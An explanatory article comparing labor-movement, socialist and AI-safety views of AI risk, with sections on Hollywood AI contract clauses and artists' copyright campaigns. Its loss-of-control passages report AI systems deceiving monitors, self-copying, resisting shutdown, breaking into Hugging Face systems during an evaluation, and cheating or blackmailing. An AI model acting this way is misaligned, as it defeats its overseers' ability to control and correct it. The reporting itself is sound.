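# Why labor and anti-capitalist movements rank AI threats differently from the AI safety community

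## Two lists of AI dangers and who draws them up

Since about 2023, trade unions, artists, socialist writers and AI safety researchers have all pressed governments and companies to put limits on artificial intelligence (AI), but they rank its dangers differently. Unions and artists mostly begin with lost jobs, surveillance at work and the unpaid use of what workers have made. Socialist writers tend to begin with ownership, because a few companies control the technology and collect the profits. Safety researchers mostly begin with the chance that people will lose control of very capable systems or use them to kill on a large scale.

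The AI safety community consists of the researchers, institutes, funders and campaigners whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They fear above all a loss of control, where AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. They focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and about whether to work inside the companies that build frontier models or to campaign for a pause, a halt to development beyond some level until developers meet stated conditions.

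The labor movement consists of trade unions, their federations and the organizations that work with them. Its main tool is collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates a binding contract on pay and conditions with an employer for a whole group of workers. Union members have different interests in AI, and in 2026 their unions split over the data centers that AI needs. The anti-capitalist left consists of writers and groups, mostly socialist or Marxist, who trace AI's harms to private ownership and production for profit. Some of them think AI barely works, while others think it works well enough to be worth taking over.

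Many people belong to more than one of these groups. The overlap is older than the term "artificial intelligence", coined in the mid-1950s.

### Wiener's warning to the autoworkers

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. On August 13, 1949, he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, the American car industry's union. In the letter, which circulates online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), Wiener said that a large corporation had asked for his advice on automatic control machinery. The solution he had in mind was a small, fast, inexpensive computer that reads instruments on the production line and controls the machines accordingly. He expected it to lead to "the factory without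 employees" and gave the car assembly line as his example. He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war forced industry to replace workers lost to the armed forces.

Wiener turned the company down, but he thought refusing was useless on its own because somebody else would soon have the same idea. He offered to back the union in either of two plans. It could go into the business of making such machines and keep the profits for an organization "dedicated to the benefit of labor", or it could try to suppress the idea completely. In the letter, he puts much of the blame on the owners, because he thought the unemployment would be disastrous "in the hands of the present industrial set-up".

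Eleven years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener warned of a different danger, that machines that learn may develop unforeseen strategies faster than their programmers can follow. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count him, along with the computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good, among the early sources of the worry about losing control of AI.

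Wiener's contact with the unions achieved little. In the 2010s a researcher working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, reviewed the episode in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* and judged his unemployment forecast naive. American unemployment had been around 6 percent when Wiener was writing and around 7 percent in later decades. One reader of the post objected that the share of men in the labor force had fallen from 87.5 percent to about 70 percent since 1950. The researcher replied that more schooling, longer lives and women entering the workforce explained much of the drop. Another reader noted that Wiener had predicted machines would devalue the human brain, while so far they had mostly devalued physical labor, an objection that is stronger now that software writes code and prose.

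Marxist critics accused Reuther of abandoning autoworkers who walked out over automation in 1954 and of telling them not to fight progress.

### The safety list

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's list of notable names also includes scholars of pandemics and a former president of Estonia, but no trade unionists.

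The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its statement on extinction risk to one short sentence. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (DW, 2023) reports that the center's preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, while acknowledging "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, counted malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment among the immediate risks. The center thus accepted that AI was already doing harm, but it also wanted the worst case discussed and made that the focus of the statement.

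A much fuller safety list is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs and which governments set in motion at their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts guided the second edition, of February 2026. In it Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories, with eight kinds of risk between them:

- **Malicious use:** AI-generated content for fraud, blackmail and other crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons.
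- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems; loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on the labor market; damage to human autonomy, for instance when people stop practicing a skill or trust a machine's answer too readily.

The safety list includes job loss. It cites an estimate that general-purpose AI could affect the tasks in around 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent in emerging ones. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment. Other studies found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and on one online platform writers' monthly earnings were down 5.2 percent four months after the release of ChatGPT. The list also includes the possibility that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of capital, which is close to what a union economist would say.

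But they measure the harm in jobs, wages and inequality. Their labor chapter doesn't cover workplace surveillance, unions or bargaining. The remedies it discusses are retraining (which has shown mixed results in studies), slower deployment, AI that complements workers instead of replacing them, and better data.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The first edition, in 2025, also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The narrower scope is meant to complement work on the wider effects by others, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, and is not a judgment that the other four subjects matter less. But all four appear on union lists, so the two sides' documents now have less in common.

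Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This requires three conditions. The system must be able to undermine human control, for example by deceiving the people who monitor it or by copying itself to other machines. It must also have a propensity to use that ability, either because somebody directs it to or because it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Finally, its environment must give it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or permission to move money. Some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the behavior in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues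 judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk.

That judgment has not held up well. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. In September a scientific panel of 40 experts concluded that the three conditions had come together, as the United Nations announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel defines loss of control more loosely, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did halt these agents, so the incident came close to loss of control by the stricter February definition but probably did not meet it. The panel also thought the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity basics, and it did not predict a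 severe loss of control. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

### The labor list

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has 65 member unions and represents nearly 15 million workers. On October 15, 2025 it published eight principles, which appear in the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) together with the harms that each should prevent. In brief, the federation wants:

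1. stronger labor rights and more collective bargaining, so that employers negotiate over new technology, with advance notice, income support and retraining if jobs go;
2. guardrails at work, including consent to data collection, human review of automated decisions, a right of appeal, and tests before and during use;
3. copyright protection, so that nobody trains AI on creative work without consent and pay;
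4. training through unions and registered apprenticeships;
5. a place for workers in AI research and development, above all where public money pays for it;
6. transparency, a right for workers to override an AI decision on professional judgment, and legal liability for companies whose systems do harm;
7. government purchasing that shuts out unsafe systems and those that harm public employees;
8. protection of civil rights and of democracy, against discriminatory algorithms and election deepfakes.

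Much of labor's list concerns algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, discipline or dismiss workers. The AFL-CIO describes surveillance systems that can alert a manager when people talk in a bathroom or say the word "union", and employers that punish workers for not smiling enough. In April 2026 Liz Shuler, the federation's president, said that an AI system had told a worker who felt ill to keep working or risk dismissal, and that the worker died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). She also presented a survey of more than 1,200 workers, in which 94 percent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them and 7 percent said their employer had disclosed such monitoring.

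None of the eight principles is about loss of control, extinction, biological weapons or cyberattacks. The federation does ask for testing and uses the words "safe" and "dangerous", but the person in danger is nearly always a worker, patient, customer or voter whom an ordinary working system has failed or wronged.

The AFL-CIO's June 2026 convention kept the eight principles and was more specific about who is to blame. The AI part of its Resolution 7, *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow*, uses the phrase "Big Tech billionaires" three times. Delegates accused these billionaires of spending a fortune in politics to block any rules and of promoting "false, utopian visions" based on technologies that are often fundamentally flawed. The delegates also added campaign objectives under the headings guardrails, guarantees and growth: worker-centered laws in every state, a stronger safety net for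 people who lose work, and worker participation at every stage of innovation. The AI part does not mention loss of control either.

Other unions' texts differ more in emphasis than in content. The Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools That Supplement Workers* (2026) ends with the eight principles, but it also raises the idea of a tax on contracts and subscriptions that include AI, to pay for retraining. The council also wants to change state laws whose language, some 25 years old, keeps public employees from bargaining over technology at all. Delegates of the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME) took up the same problem in August 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), they insisted that AI become a mandatory subject of bargaining, which means employers have no right to refuse to negotiate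 over it. They also opposed any AI that decides people's rights or benefits, as well as pre-emption, in which a national law cancels or blocks state laws on the same subject.

The European list is longer and its tone more legislative. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) adopted seven demands in March 2025, set out in *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (2025). It wants a European Union directive on algorithmic systems at work, rules on liability for damage caused by AI, action against monopolies, public investment in European AI, and protection for the badly paid people, many of them in poorer countries, who label training data and screen disturbing content. Environmental damage has a separate heading. The confederation relies on the work of Daron Acemoglu, the Nobel-winning MIT economist, who is also a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*.

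### Two threat models

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what steps, to whom, and what would stop it. The term comes from computer security, where engineers ask who might attack a system and how. The 2023 extinction statement specifies only the victims (everybody), while the longer documents specify all four parts.

| | Loss of control (Bengio and colleagues) | Harm to workers (AFL-CIO) |
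|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | A capable AI system with goals that nobody intended, or that someone directs to escape control | Employers and technology companies that put profit over people, and officials who trust them |
| **Steps** | Developers give the system access and permissions; it hides its actions, evades oversight and resists shutdown | Employers bring in AI without negotiating; software monitors, scores and disciplines; jobs get worse or disappear |
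| **Victims** | Potentially all of humanity | Workers first, then the public |
| **Remedy** | Better training methods, tests, monitoring, limits on access and permissions | Bargaining, notice, human review, consent and pay, liability, worker-centered laws |

The row for causes makes the gap look a little wider than it is. Bengio and colleagues write that competition may push companies to spend less on safeguards. Bengio put this more strongly in September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He said the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks and say that they are locked in a race to make them more powerful. Most unionists would recognize this description of the companies, but they disagree with him about what the product then does. In the union account, the trouble is that the software does roughly what the employer bought it to do.

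Labor organizations and AI safety researchers also mean different things by "control". The ETUC holds that AI is neither good nor bad for workers, and that the outcome depends on how people use it and "by whom it is being controlled". Its "human-in-control principle" gives workers and their representatives the right to challenge and overturn an AI decision about their jobs. Safety researchers ask whether any human could overturn an AI's decision. Solving one of these problems does little to solve the other. An AI model that obeyed its operator perfectly would greatly ease fears about loss of control, but it would give a warehouse worker no more power over decisions about her job, because the operator is her employer. A contract that barred dismissal by algorithm would protect her, but it would not stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test environment.

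The two groups also differ over how capable AI is. Fear of losing control of AI grows as AI gets better, but the AFL-CIO's delegates described a technology that often doesn't work and still threatens jobs. According to AFSCME, state and local governments are short of money, and officials use the availability of AI tools "as an excuse" to cut services and jobs. Workers can therefore lose their jobs whether or not the software can do them. Because the union case depends fairly little on how capable AI is, unions have less reason to follow the evidence on capabilities that alarms safety researchers.

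Each side has taken up a few of the other's concerns. Among the grievances in its August resolution, AFSCME notes that researchers and others have found AI systems "to cheat, manipulate and blackmail", the kind of result that safety researchers publish. None of the union's demands deals with it. A teachers' union went further in 2026 and took up the safety warnings directly. In the spring of 2026, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, joined the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute and other groups in a letter urging Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI law. The Future of Life Institute, a safety organization that had called for a pause on frontier models in 2023, added its name after the letter had gone to Congress, according to *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

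## Film and television writers and actors: bargaining over replacement, 2023 to 2026

Hollywood's writers and actors were among the first workers to win binding contract rules on AI, and they did so through two strikes. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers, stopped work on May 2, 2023, the same month that the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction. The strike was against the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services. ChatGPT had been available for five months. According to the Guild's magazine, Written By, studios were already looking for ways to give more work to fewer writers, and AI threatened to become another.

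### The two strikes

The writers' dispute was mostly about pay, staffing and streaming. AI comes last in the table of demands, studio offers and outcomes that the WGA (2023) published after reaching a deal. The union wanted a ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts, on treating AI text as source material, and on training AI with members' scripts. The studios rejected the proposal and offered an annual meeting to discuss advances in technology. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, studios have always been reluctant to accept contract language on technology they have no record of using, and in 2023 that led to deadlock.

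The writers' strike lasted 148 days. The union estimated that its demands were worth $429 million a year, the studios' last offer before the strike $86 million, and the final contract $233 million. The writers got most of what they wanted on AI, except for the ban on training models.

SAG-AFTRA, the union of film, television and radio performers, struck for 118 days, from mid-July to November. The union's AI dispute with the studios was about digital replicas, computer-made copies of a real performer's face, body or voice. As the strike began, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told reporters that the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans forever. The studios' alliance called this false and said that a company could use a scan only in the film for which it had hired the actor, and would need consent for any other use.

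Loss of control was not an issue in either strike, and the safety organizations had no visible role. SAG-AFTRA later joined them in supporting a frontier-safety bill in California.

### How a bad draft can cut a good writer's pay

How much a writer earns depends heavily on who wrote the first draft. The writers' contract sets a minimum fee for every kind of writing job, and starting a script pays far more than repairing someone else's. The first writer also has a better claim to the screen credit. Residuals, the payments writers get when a studio reuses a film or show, depend on that credit. Writers of original work can also earn what the contract calls separated rights, such as extra money for sequels.

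Suppose a studio executive has a chatbot write a screenplay and then hires a writer to "rewrite" it. If the chatbot's draft counts as a script, the studio pays her only for a rewrite, even if the draft is so bad that she has to invent most of the story and dialogue. A worse model leaves her with more to fix for the same fee, while the studio saves money almost regardless of the draft's quality.

Writers argue that even bad AI can take jobs, and AFSCME makes the same argument about officials who use AI as an "excuse" for cuts. Employers harm writers by relabeling their work and paying less for it, and the remedy is a contract clause that prevents the relabeling. The argument is stronger on pay than on jobs because somebody still has to make the script filmable. A bad model would probably leave writers with fewer weeks of work at lower rates rather than replace them entirely.

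The technology has to be somewhat better to replace actors than writers, because the audience sees the result. But a digital replica gets much of its quality from the person it copies. Performers feared that a studio could turn one day's work into many days of footage and pay them for only one day.

### What the 2023 contracts settled

Under the 2023 writers' contract, no AI system counts as a writer, including older kinds such as visual effects software, so nothing AI produces can be "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, stories and similar work. The WGA explains that if a company gives a writer AI text, the text is neither assigned material, which affects pay, nor source material, which affects credit, and the company can't use it to deny the writer separated rights. John Rogers, a Guild board member, explained in LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms in WGA Deal Set Guardrails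 for the Industry* that AI output "does not stand on its own", so a studio can't treat it like a book to adapt. The rule covers only text that nobody has published or exploited before, so a studio that adapted an AI-written novel already on sale would probably not be bound by it.

Companies must tell a writer if any material they give her was generated by AI or contains AI text. A writer may use AI if the company agrees and she follows its policies, but no company can require her to. Rogers said every writer he knew loathed the technology, and that the union was leaving room for uses that might turn out to be acceptable, such as research. The companies also agreed to discuss their use of AI with the Guild at least twice a year if it asks, up from the studios' original offer of once a year.

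The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on Guild members' scripts. The Guild only reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law, and Good Morning America pointed out at the time that the deal doesn't stop studios from doing it.

Under the 2023 rules, a studio generally needed an actor's consent to use a digital replica, but there were some large exceptions. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several alongside the later changes. Producers could alter a performance digitally without asking again, so long as the change stayed within what the actor had "scripted, performed and/or recorded". They could use a replica to dub an actor into another language without asking at all. A producer using a replica it had not made, such as one the actor already owned, needed consent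 and had to pay into the union's benefit funds, but there was no minimum fee. To use synthetics, which are AI-made characters that look like real people but copy nobody in particular, a producer had only to notify the union and bargain.

### One script, four fees

In this example, a studio has generated a full screenplay with a chatbot and wants a writer to make it filmable. The film's budget is $5 million or more, and the writer is on minimum pay under a contract signed between May 2026 and May 2027. The fees below come from rates the AMPTP (2026) published, the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) and the 2026 agreement, which the WGA (2026) posted in full.

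| What the studio hands the writer | What the job would be | Minimum fee |
|---|---|---|
| AI screenplay, if it counted as a script | Rewrite | $46,152 |
| AI screenplay, if it counted as a script and she had to replace nearly all of it | "Page-one rewrite", a category new in 2026 | $57,500 |
| A novel | Screenplay based on existing material | $103,822 |
| AI screenplay, under the actual rule | Original screenplay | $126,899 |

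Under the actual rule, the writer earns $80,747 more than she would for an ordinary rewrite. That figure slightly overstates the gap, because the original screenplay fee covers two drafts and the rewrite fee covers one. The first draft alone earns $92,305, twice the rewrite fee to within a dollar, so without the rule a studio could halve the price of a draft by generating a bad one with AI first. Because the AI text does not legally count as source material, she also earns more than she would for adapting a novel.

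She also gains a better chance of further work. A writer hired for a first draft at 225 percent of the minimum or less is entitled to a paid rewrite afterward. For an original screenplay without a treatment (a prose outline), the limit is $285,523, according to the WGA's *The Writers’ Deal Hub*. A writer hired only to rewrite has no such guarantee.

Many writers earn more than the minimum, so the loss from relabeling would have varied. But relabeling would have affected the most common type of deal, the first draft. The WGA East's *Screen Compensation Guide* (2025) analyzes nearly 800 deals for high-budget films under the 2023 contract, and more than half are for first drafts.

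### The 2026 renewals

The writers renewed their contract in April 2026 without a strike. It runs to May 1, 2030, four years instead of the usual three. The WGA reports in its summary that it kept all the 2023 protections and added one. A company must now notify the Guild if it licenses writers' work for training AI, and the Guild can ask for a meeting to discuss the license, including any pay for writers. This applies only when the company receives payment, the buyer is not an affiliate, and the AI system is commercial and open to the public. A studio that trains a model for its own use does not have to give notice under this clause, and the Guild cannot veto the licenses it is told about.

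The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* describes the contract summary as fairly light on AI. LRI Online, which advises employers on labor relations, judged that almost nothing had changed. LRI has an interest in making union gains look small, but its judgment here is about right.

The Guild's own summary partly explains why. Its health fund was a key focus of the talks. The cost of the plan's in-network care had risen 13 percent a year since 2019, while the industry had shrunk and fewer writers had jobs. The new contract should add at least $321 million in contributions to the fund over four years. The 2023 rules had also held, as far as the Guild could tell, which probably made a second fight over them less urgent.

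The actors changed more. Their talks began on February 9, 2026 and ended on May 2, and on June 4 members ratified the agreement with 91.42 percent of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The studios had asked for a four-year term for the sake of stability, and the union agreed once they had made it worthwhile. Several of the new terms close the exceptions of 2023:

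- A replica that a producer builds from ordinary footage, without a scan, now has the same protection as one made from a scan.
- "Scripted" now means a script that the actor had received by the last day of filming the scene, so a producer can't write a new one later and call the change scripted.
- Dubbing with a replica requires consent, for productions that start filming on or after July 1, 2027.
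- If a producer uses a replica that it did not make, it pays at least the daily rate for an actor, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them.
- Producers remain responsible for a replica after selling it, unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same duties.

Producers must also be able to state a business reason when they ask to scan someone, although they don't have to volunteer it. The clause on training licenses is nearly the same as the writers'.

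The hardest bargaining on AI seems to have been over synthetic performers. An AI "actress" called Tilly Norwood had attracted a lot of publicity, and people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a "Tilly Tax", under which a producer using a synthetic performer would pay into a union fund what a human would have earned. Two studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the studios. The parties instead agreed on a standard under which producers don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. Producers must notify the union and bargain, and if they break the agreement, the union can seek damages larger than the wage a human would have received.

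Nobody defined "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland argues that the vagueness helps the union because producers take a risk when they can't predict an arbitrator's ruling. He also expects each case to take about a month, a difficult delay for a production on a schedule. Union leaders told the Associated Press (2026) that the rules would keep the use of AI actors minimal. That may be right while synthetic performers are a novelty, but a large studio determined to use them could plan for the delay and might well win a few cases.

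SAG-AFTRA members ratified four-year television animation contracts in October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). The contracts also expand AI protections, according to Lang (2026) in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*.

### Enforcement and jobs since 2023

The evidence on enforcement is thin and comes mostly from the unions. In 2025 Written By reported that the Guild had met with every major studio and had seen no evidence that any of them was assigning AI-written material to writers. That is consistent with the rule working, but the rule depends on companies disclosing their own use of AI. The Guild also depends on its members to notice violations, and asks writers who come across AI on a job to contact its research department. A writer who receives five pages of notes can't easily tell whether a person or AI wrote them.

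The Guild also tells members to refuse to let companies use AI to transcribe pitch meetings, because a transcript amounts to free written material. The dispute over unpaid writing predates AI. When the actors' rules on synthetics took effect in the summer of 2026, no studio had yet tested them.

The industry has lost jobs despite the contracts. The Guild writes that the industry's contraction has reduced the number of jobs and left more writers relying on coverage they earned in better years. SAG-AFTRA objects to "runaway production", film and television work that has left the United States. At the AFL-CIO's convention in June 2026, delegates unanimously passed the union's resolution supporting federal tax incentives to bring that work back, according to SAG-AFTRA (2026). Neither union blames AI for these losses. AI may have contributed, but the available evidence doesn't show that it did.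 The larger threat to Hollywood jobs since 2023 has been that studios produce less and make a larger share of it elsewhere.

### What a contract can't stop

Union contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so a producer that hasn't signed can film an AI script with synthetic actors and owe the unions nothing. The contracts are also weak in some parts of the signatories' own business, such as microdramas, which are short serials filmed vertically for phones. An AMPTP company that makes one today can negotiate actors' rates freely. If such companies move beyond experimenting with microdramas, SAG-AFTRA can ask for talks, and if the talks fail, it can publish recommendations for actors negotiating alone.

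Poydock and Sanders see bargaining as a remedy that too few workers can use. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026), they say unions have won limits on surveillance and protection against displacement, and they want lawmakers to pass bills such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to organize. Such bills would help workers without a union, but they wouldn't help a writer whose studio has cut its output by a third, since neither contract fixes how many films or series a studio must make.

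The writers did win something close to a guarantee of jobs on each series, through a staffing rule unrelated to AI. In 2023 they demanded minimum staffs of up to 12 writers, and the studios refused to make a counteroffer before the strike. The settlement requires at least three writers for a season of up to six episodes, five for seven to 12 episodes and six for longer seasons. The rule protects jobs however good AI is, but it exempts seasons written by a single writer. Until recently, only a few unusually productive people could write a season alone. A writer with a capable model and the studio's consent might do it routinely, and the AI clauses would not prevent this because they let writers choose to use AI.

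Films have no staffing rule. The AI terms specify what a studio owes the writers it hires, but it is much less clear what the Guild could do if a studio hired no writers and filmed a chatbot's script unedited. This hardly mattered with the models of 2023, because few people would have wanted to watch the result. The union's threat model works best when AI is mediocre and employers are greedy, and it is less useful if a model can do the whole job.

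Very capable models would also weaken strikes, which give workers bargaining power because employers lose something when they refuse to work. SAG-AFTRA recognized part of this problem in 2026 and won a ban on using an actor's replica during a strike, wherever the studio would need the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. But the ban covers only copies of real people, and a studio with good enough synthetic performers would not need copies. The two unions' contracts expire in the spring and summer of 2030. What the unions can win then will depend partly on how good the models have become, which they could mostly ignore in 2023.

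## Training data as enclosure: the campaigns of artists, authors and musicians

The Writers Guild got the studios to notify it when they license scripts for AI training, but it could not stop the licensing. Most artists, authors and musicians have no such contract. They work freelance, and the companies that trained AI on their work have never employed them. They have instead turned to copyright law, lawsuits and public campaigns, and the left-wing writers among them often describe the training as enclosure.

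### From common land to training data

Villagers in much of England once had rights over land they did not own. A family might graze a cow on the common, cut turf for fuel or gather grain after the harvest. Enclosure ended those rights when landowners fenced the land and used it as private property, often for sheep. Enclosure began in the late Middle Ages, mostly without legal authority, and from the mid-18th century landowners did it mainly through acts of Parliament.

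Karl Marx told this history in part 8 of the first volume of *Capital* (1867), on "so-called primitive accumulation". He argued that capitalism needed a mass of people with nothing to sell but their labor, as well as the first fortunes, which economists of his day liked to explain by thrift. Landowners and the state, he wrote, had created this mass by force. He defined the process as "divorcing the producer from the means of production". The Tudor kings had legislated against enclosure, with little success, but by the 18th century, Marx wrote, "the law itself becomes now the instrument of the theft". He counted more than 3.5 million acres of common land that landlords took between 1801 and 1831 without compensating farm laborers.

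Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. Many people, over generations, build up a stock of writing, pictures, music and code, along with the skills to make more.
2. Companies copy that stock without asking or paying.
3. Training turns the copies into a model that one company owns, and the company charges for access to it.
4. The model's output competes with the people whose work went into it, so they earn less and have less to bargain with.

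The Canadian writer Naomi Klein made a version of this argument in the Guardian in May 2023, accusing the richest companies in history of seizing human knowledge and "walling it off inside proprietary products". The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts part of the argument, conceding that models could not learn without human creativity and that their outputs "may compete with the very creators they learn from".

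One weakness in the comparison with land is that a villager who lost the common could no longer graze a cow there, while a novelist whose book a company has copied still has the book. Campaigners can reply that the villager needed the land to make a living, and that writers stand to lose their living too. But the whole argument then depends on the fourth step, the claim that models compete with writers. If they did not, the copying would do writers little material harm.

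The enclosure analogy also fits poorly because most of the copied work was never a commons. A novel in copyright is the private property of its author or publisher. Wikipedia, public forums and open-source code are closer to common land, because people contributed to them for everyone's use. In 2003 the legal scholar James Boyle used the phrase "second enclosure movement" for the spread of intellectual property, so in his account copyright is itself a form of enclosure.

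### What the campaigns asked for

The Human Artistry Campaign started at the South by Southwest festival in March 2023, two months before the Hollywood writers' strike. More than 40 organizations supported it, including the trade associations of American record labels and music publishers, according to a Variety report quoted in Currier's *Jim Aswad, Variety; AI and Copyright*. In October 2024 thousands of artists signed a separate letter protesting unlicensed training. The signatories included members of ABBA, Radiohead and The Cure, the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and the actor Julianne Moore (Associated Press, *AI sparks backlash from ABBA, Radiohead, and The Cure*, 2024).

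On January 22, 2026, the Human Artistry Campaign launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation" with advertisements in newspapers and at bus stops and the backing of nearly 800 creators. Authors Guild members who signed include George Saunders, Jonathan Franzen and Jodi Picoult. The signatories wanted enforceable rules on transparency, licensing and payment rather than a ban on AI, according to the radio station WSTW (2026). IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) notes that several AI companies had already signed licensing deals, which gave the signatories an answer to the claim that licensing can't work at this scale.

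The first threat the campaigners named was lost income, and they blamed technology companies for it. Their broad coalition includes the American Federation of Musicians, according to Allegro's *“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026), and the record industry's lobbies, even though musicians have fought those lobbies over royalties for decades. Unions have a direct interest in copyright even when their members don't own any. The AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* points out that sales and licensing pay for many entertainment workers' health insurance and pensions, and the AFL-CIO's eight principles include consent and pay for training data.

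Copyright is poorly suited to some of what campaigners want to protect. Global Voices (2026) reported in April that Aboriginal cultural workers in Australia had joined artists and journalists in a "Stop AI Theft" campaign. Copyright usually protects an identifiable author's work for a limited time. A community may hold a design or story collectively and indefinitely, which makes it much closer to common land than a bestselling novel is.

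### The British exception

The campaigns' clearest political win came in Britain, over a December 2024 government proposal to let AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Marx's point about law as the instrument of enclosure fits this case best, because Parliament would have made the copying legal.

The proposal drew 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected it. Many were individual artists using template letters from campaign groups, so the total is better evidence of how well they had organized than of general opinion. They argued that an opt-out would be impractical and that models would be trained on their work to compete with them. Some people in AI and research objected instead that the plan was stricter than the rules abroad. More than 1,000 musicians, among them Kate Bush and Damon Albarn, released a nearly silent album in protest. American campaigners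 later held it up as a model for their own fight in Congress, in text that script.ie (2026) reprinted.

On March 18, 2026, the government announced that the exception was no longer its preferred option. It said there was no consensus on how to reform copyright, and that it would not do so until it was confident a reform would work. Creators had stopped the new law but had won neither payment nor a duty on companies to disclose what they train on. Phelan's *Protect creators' rights* reports that when more than 10,000 people signed a petition for such a duty, the government replied in August that it was looking at best practice.

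By October it was unclear which minister was responsible for AI and copyright, and Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture, wrote to the government to ask (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked what had happened to a consultation on digital replicas due that summer.

The victory is also narrow because developers can train their models outside Britain. The government expects most training to happen in countries with the most permissive rules. British law could still matter for companies that sell in Britain, but British musicians probably have more to gain or lose from American court rulings than from new laws at home.

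### What the American courts have decided

American cases depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. They are more likely to find a use fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work.

The most expensive case so far began in 2024, when the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them for that purpose, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. The authors could therefore go to trial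 over the piracy but not over the training.

Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, the largest recovery ever in a copyright case, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The settlement covers 482,460 books at about $3,000 each, and owners had claimed 91.3 percent of them by April, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), of July 20. To qualify, books needed a standard book number and timely registration with the US Copyright Office, which shut out many self-published and foreign authors. A few hundred owners opted out, and several people have appealed the approval.

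An author will receive less than $3,000 per book because legal fees and about $15 million in administrative costs come out of the settlement. The lawyers had agreed to ask for no more than 25 percent. If they had received the full 25 percent, about $1.1 billion would remain, or roughly $2,500 for each book claimed. An author who splits that evenly with a publisher would get about $1,250. The judge granted only part of the lawyers' request, so the actual amount should be somewhat higher.

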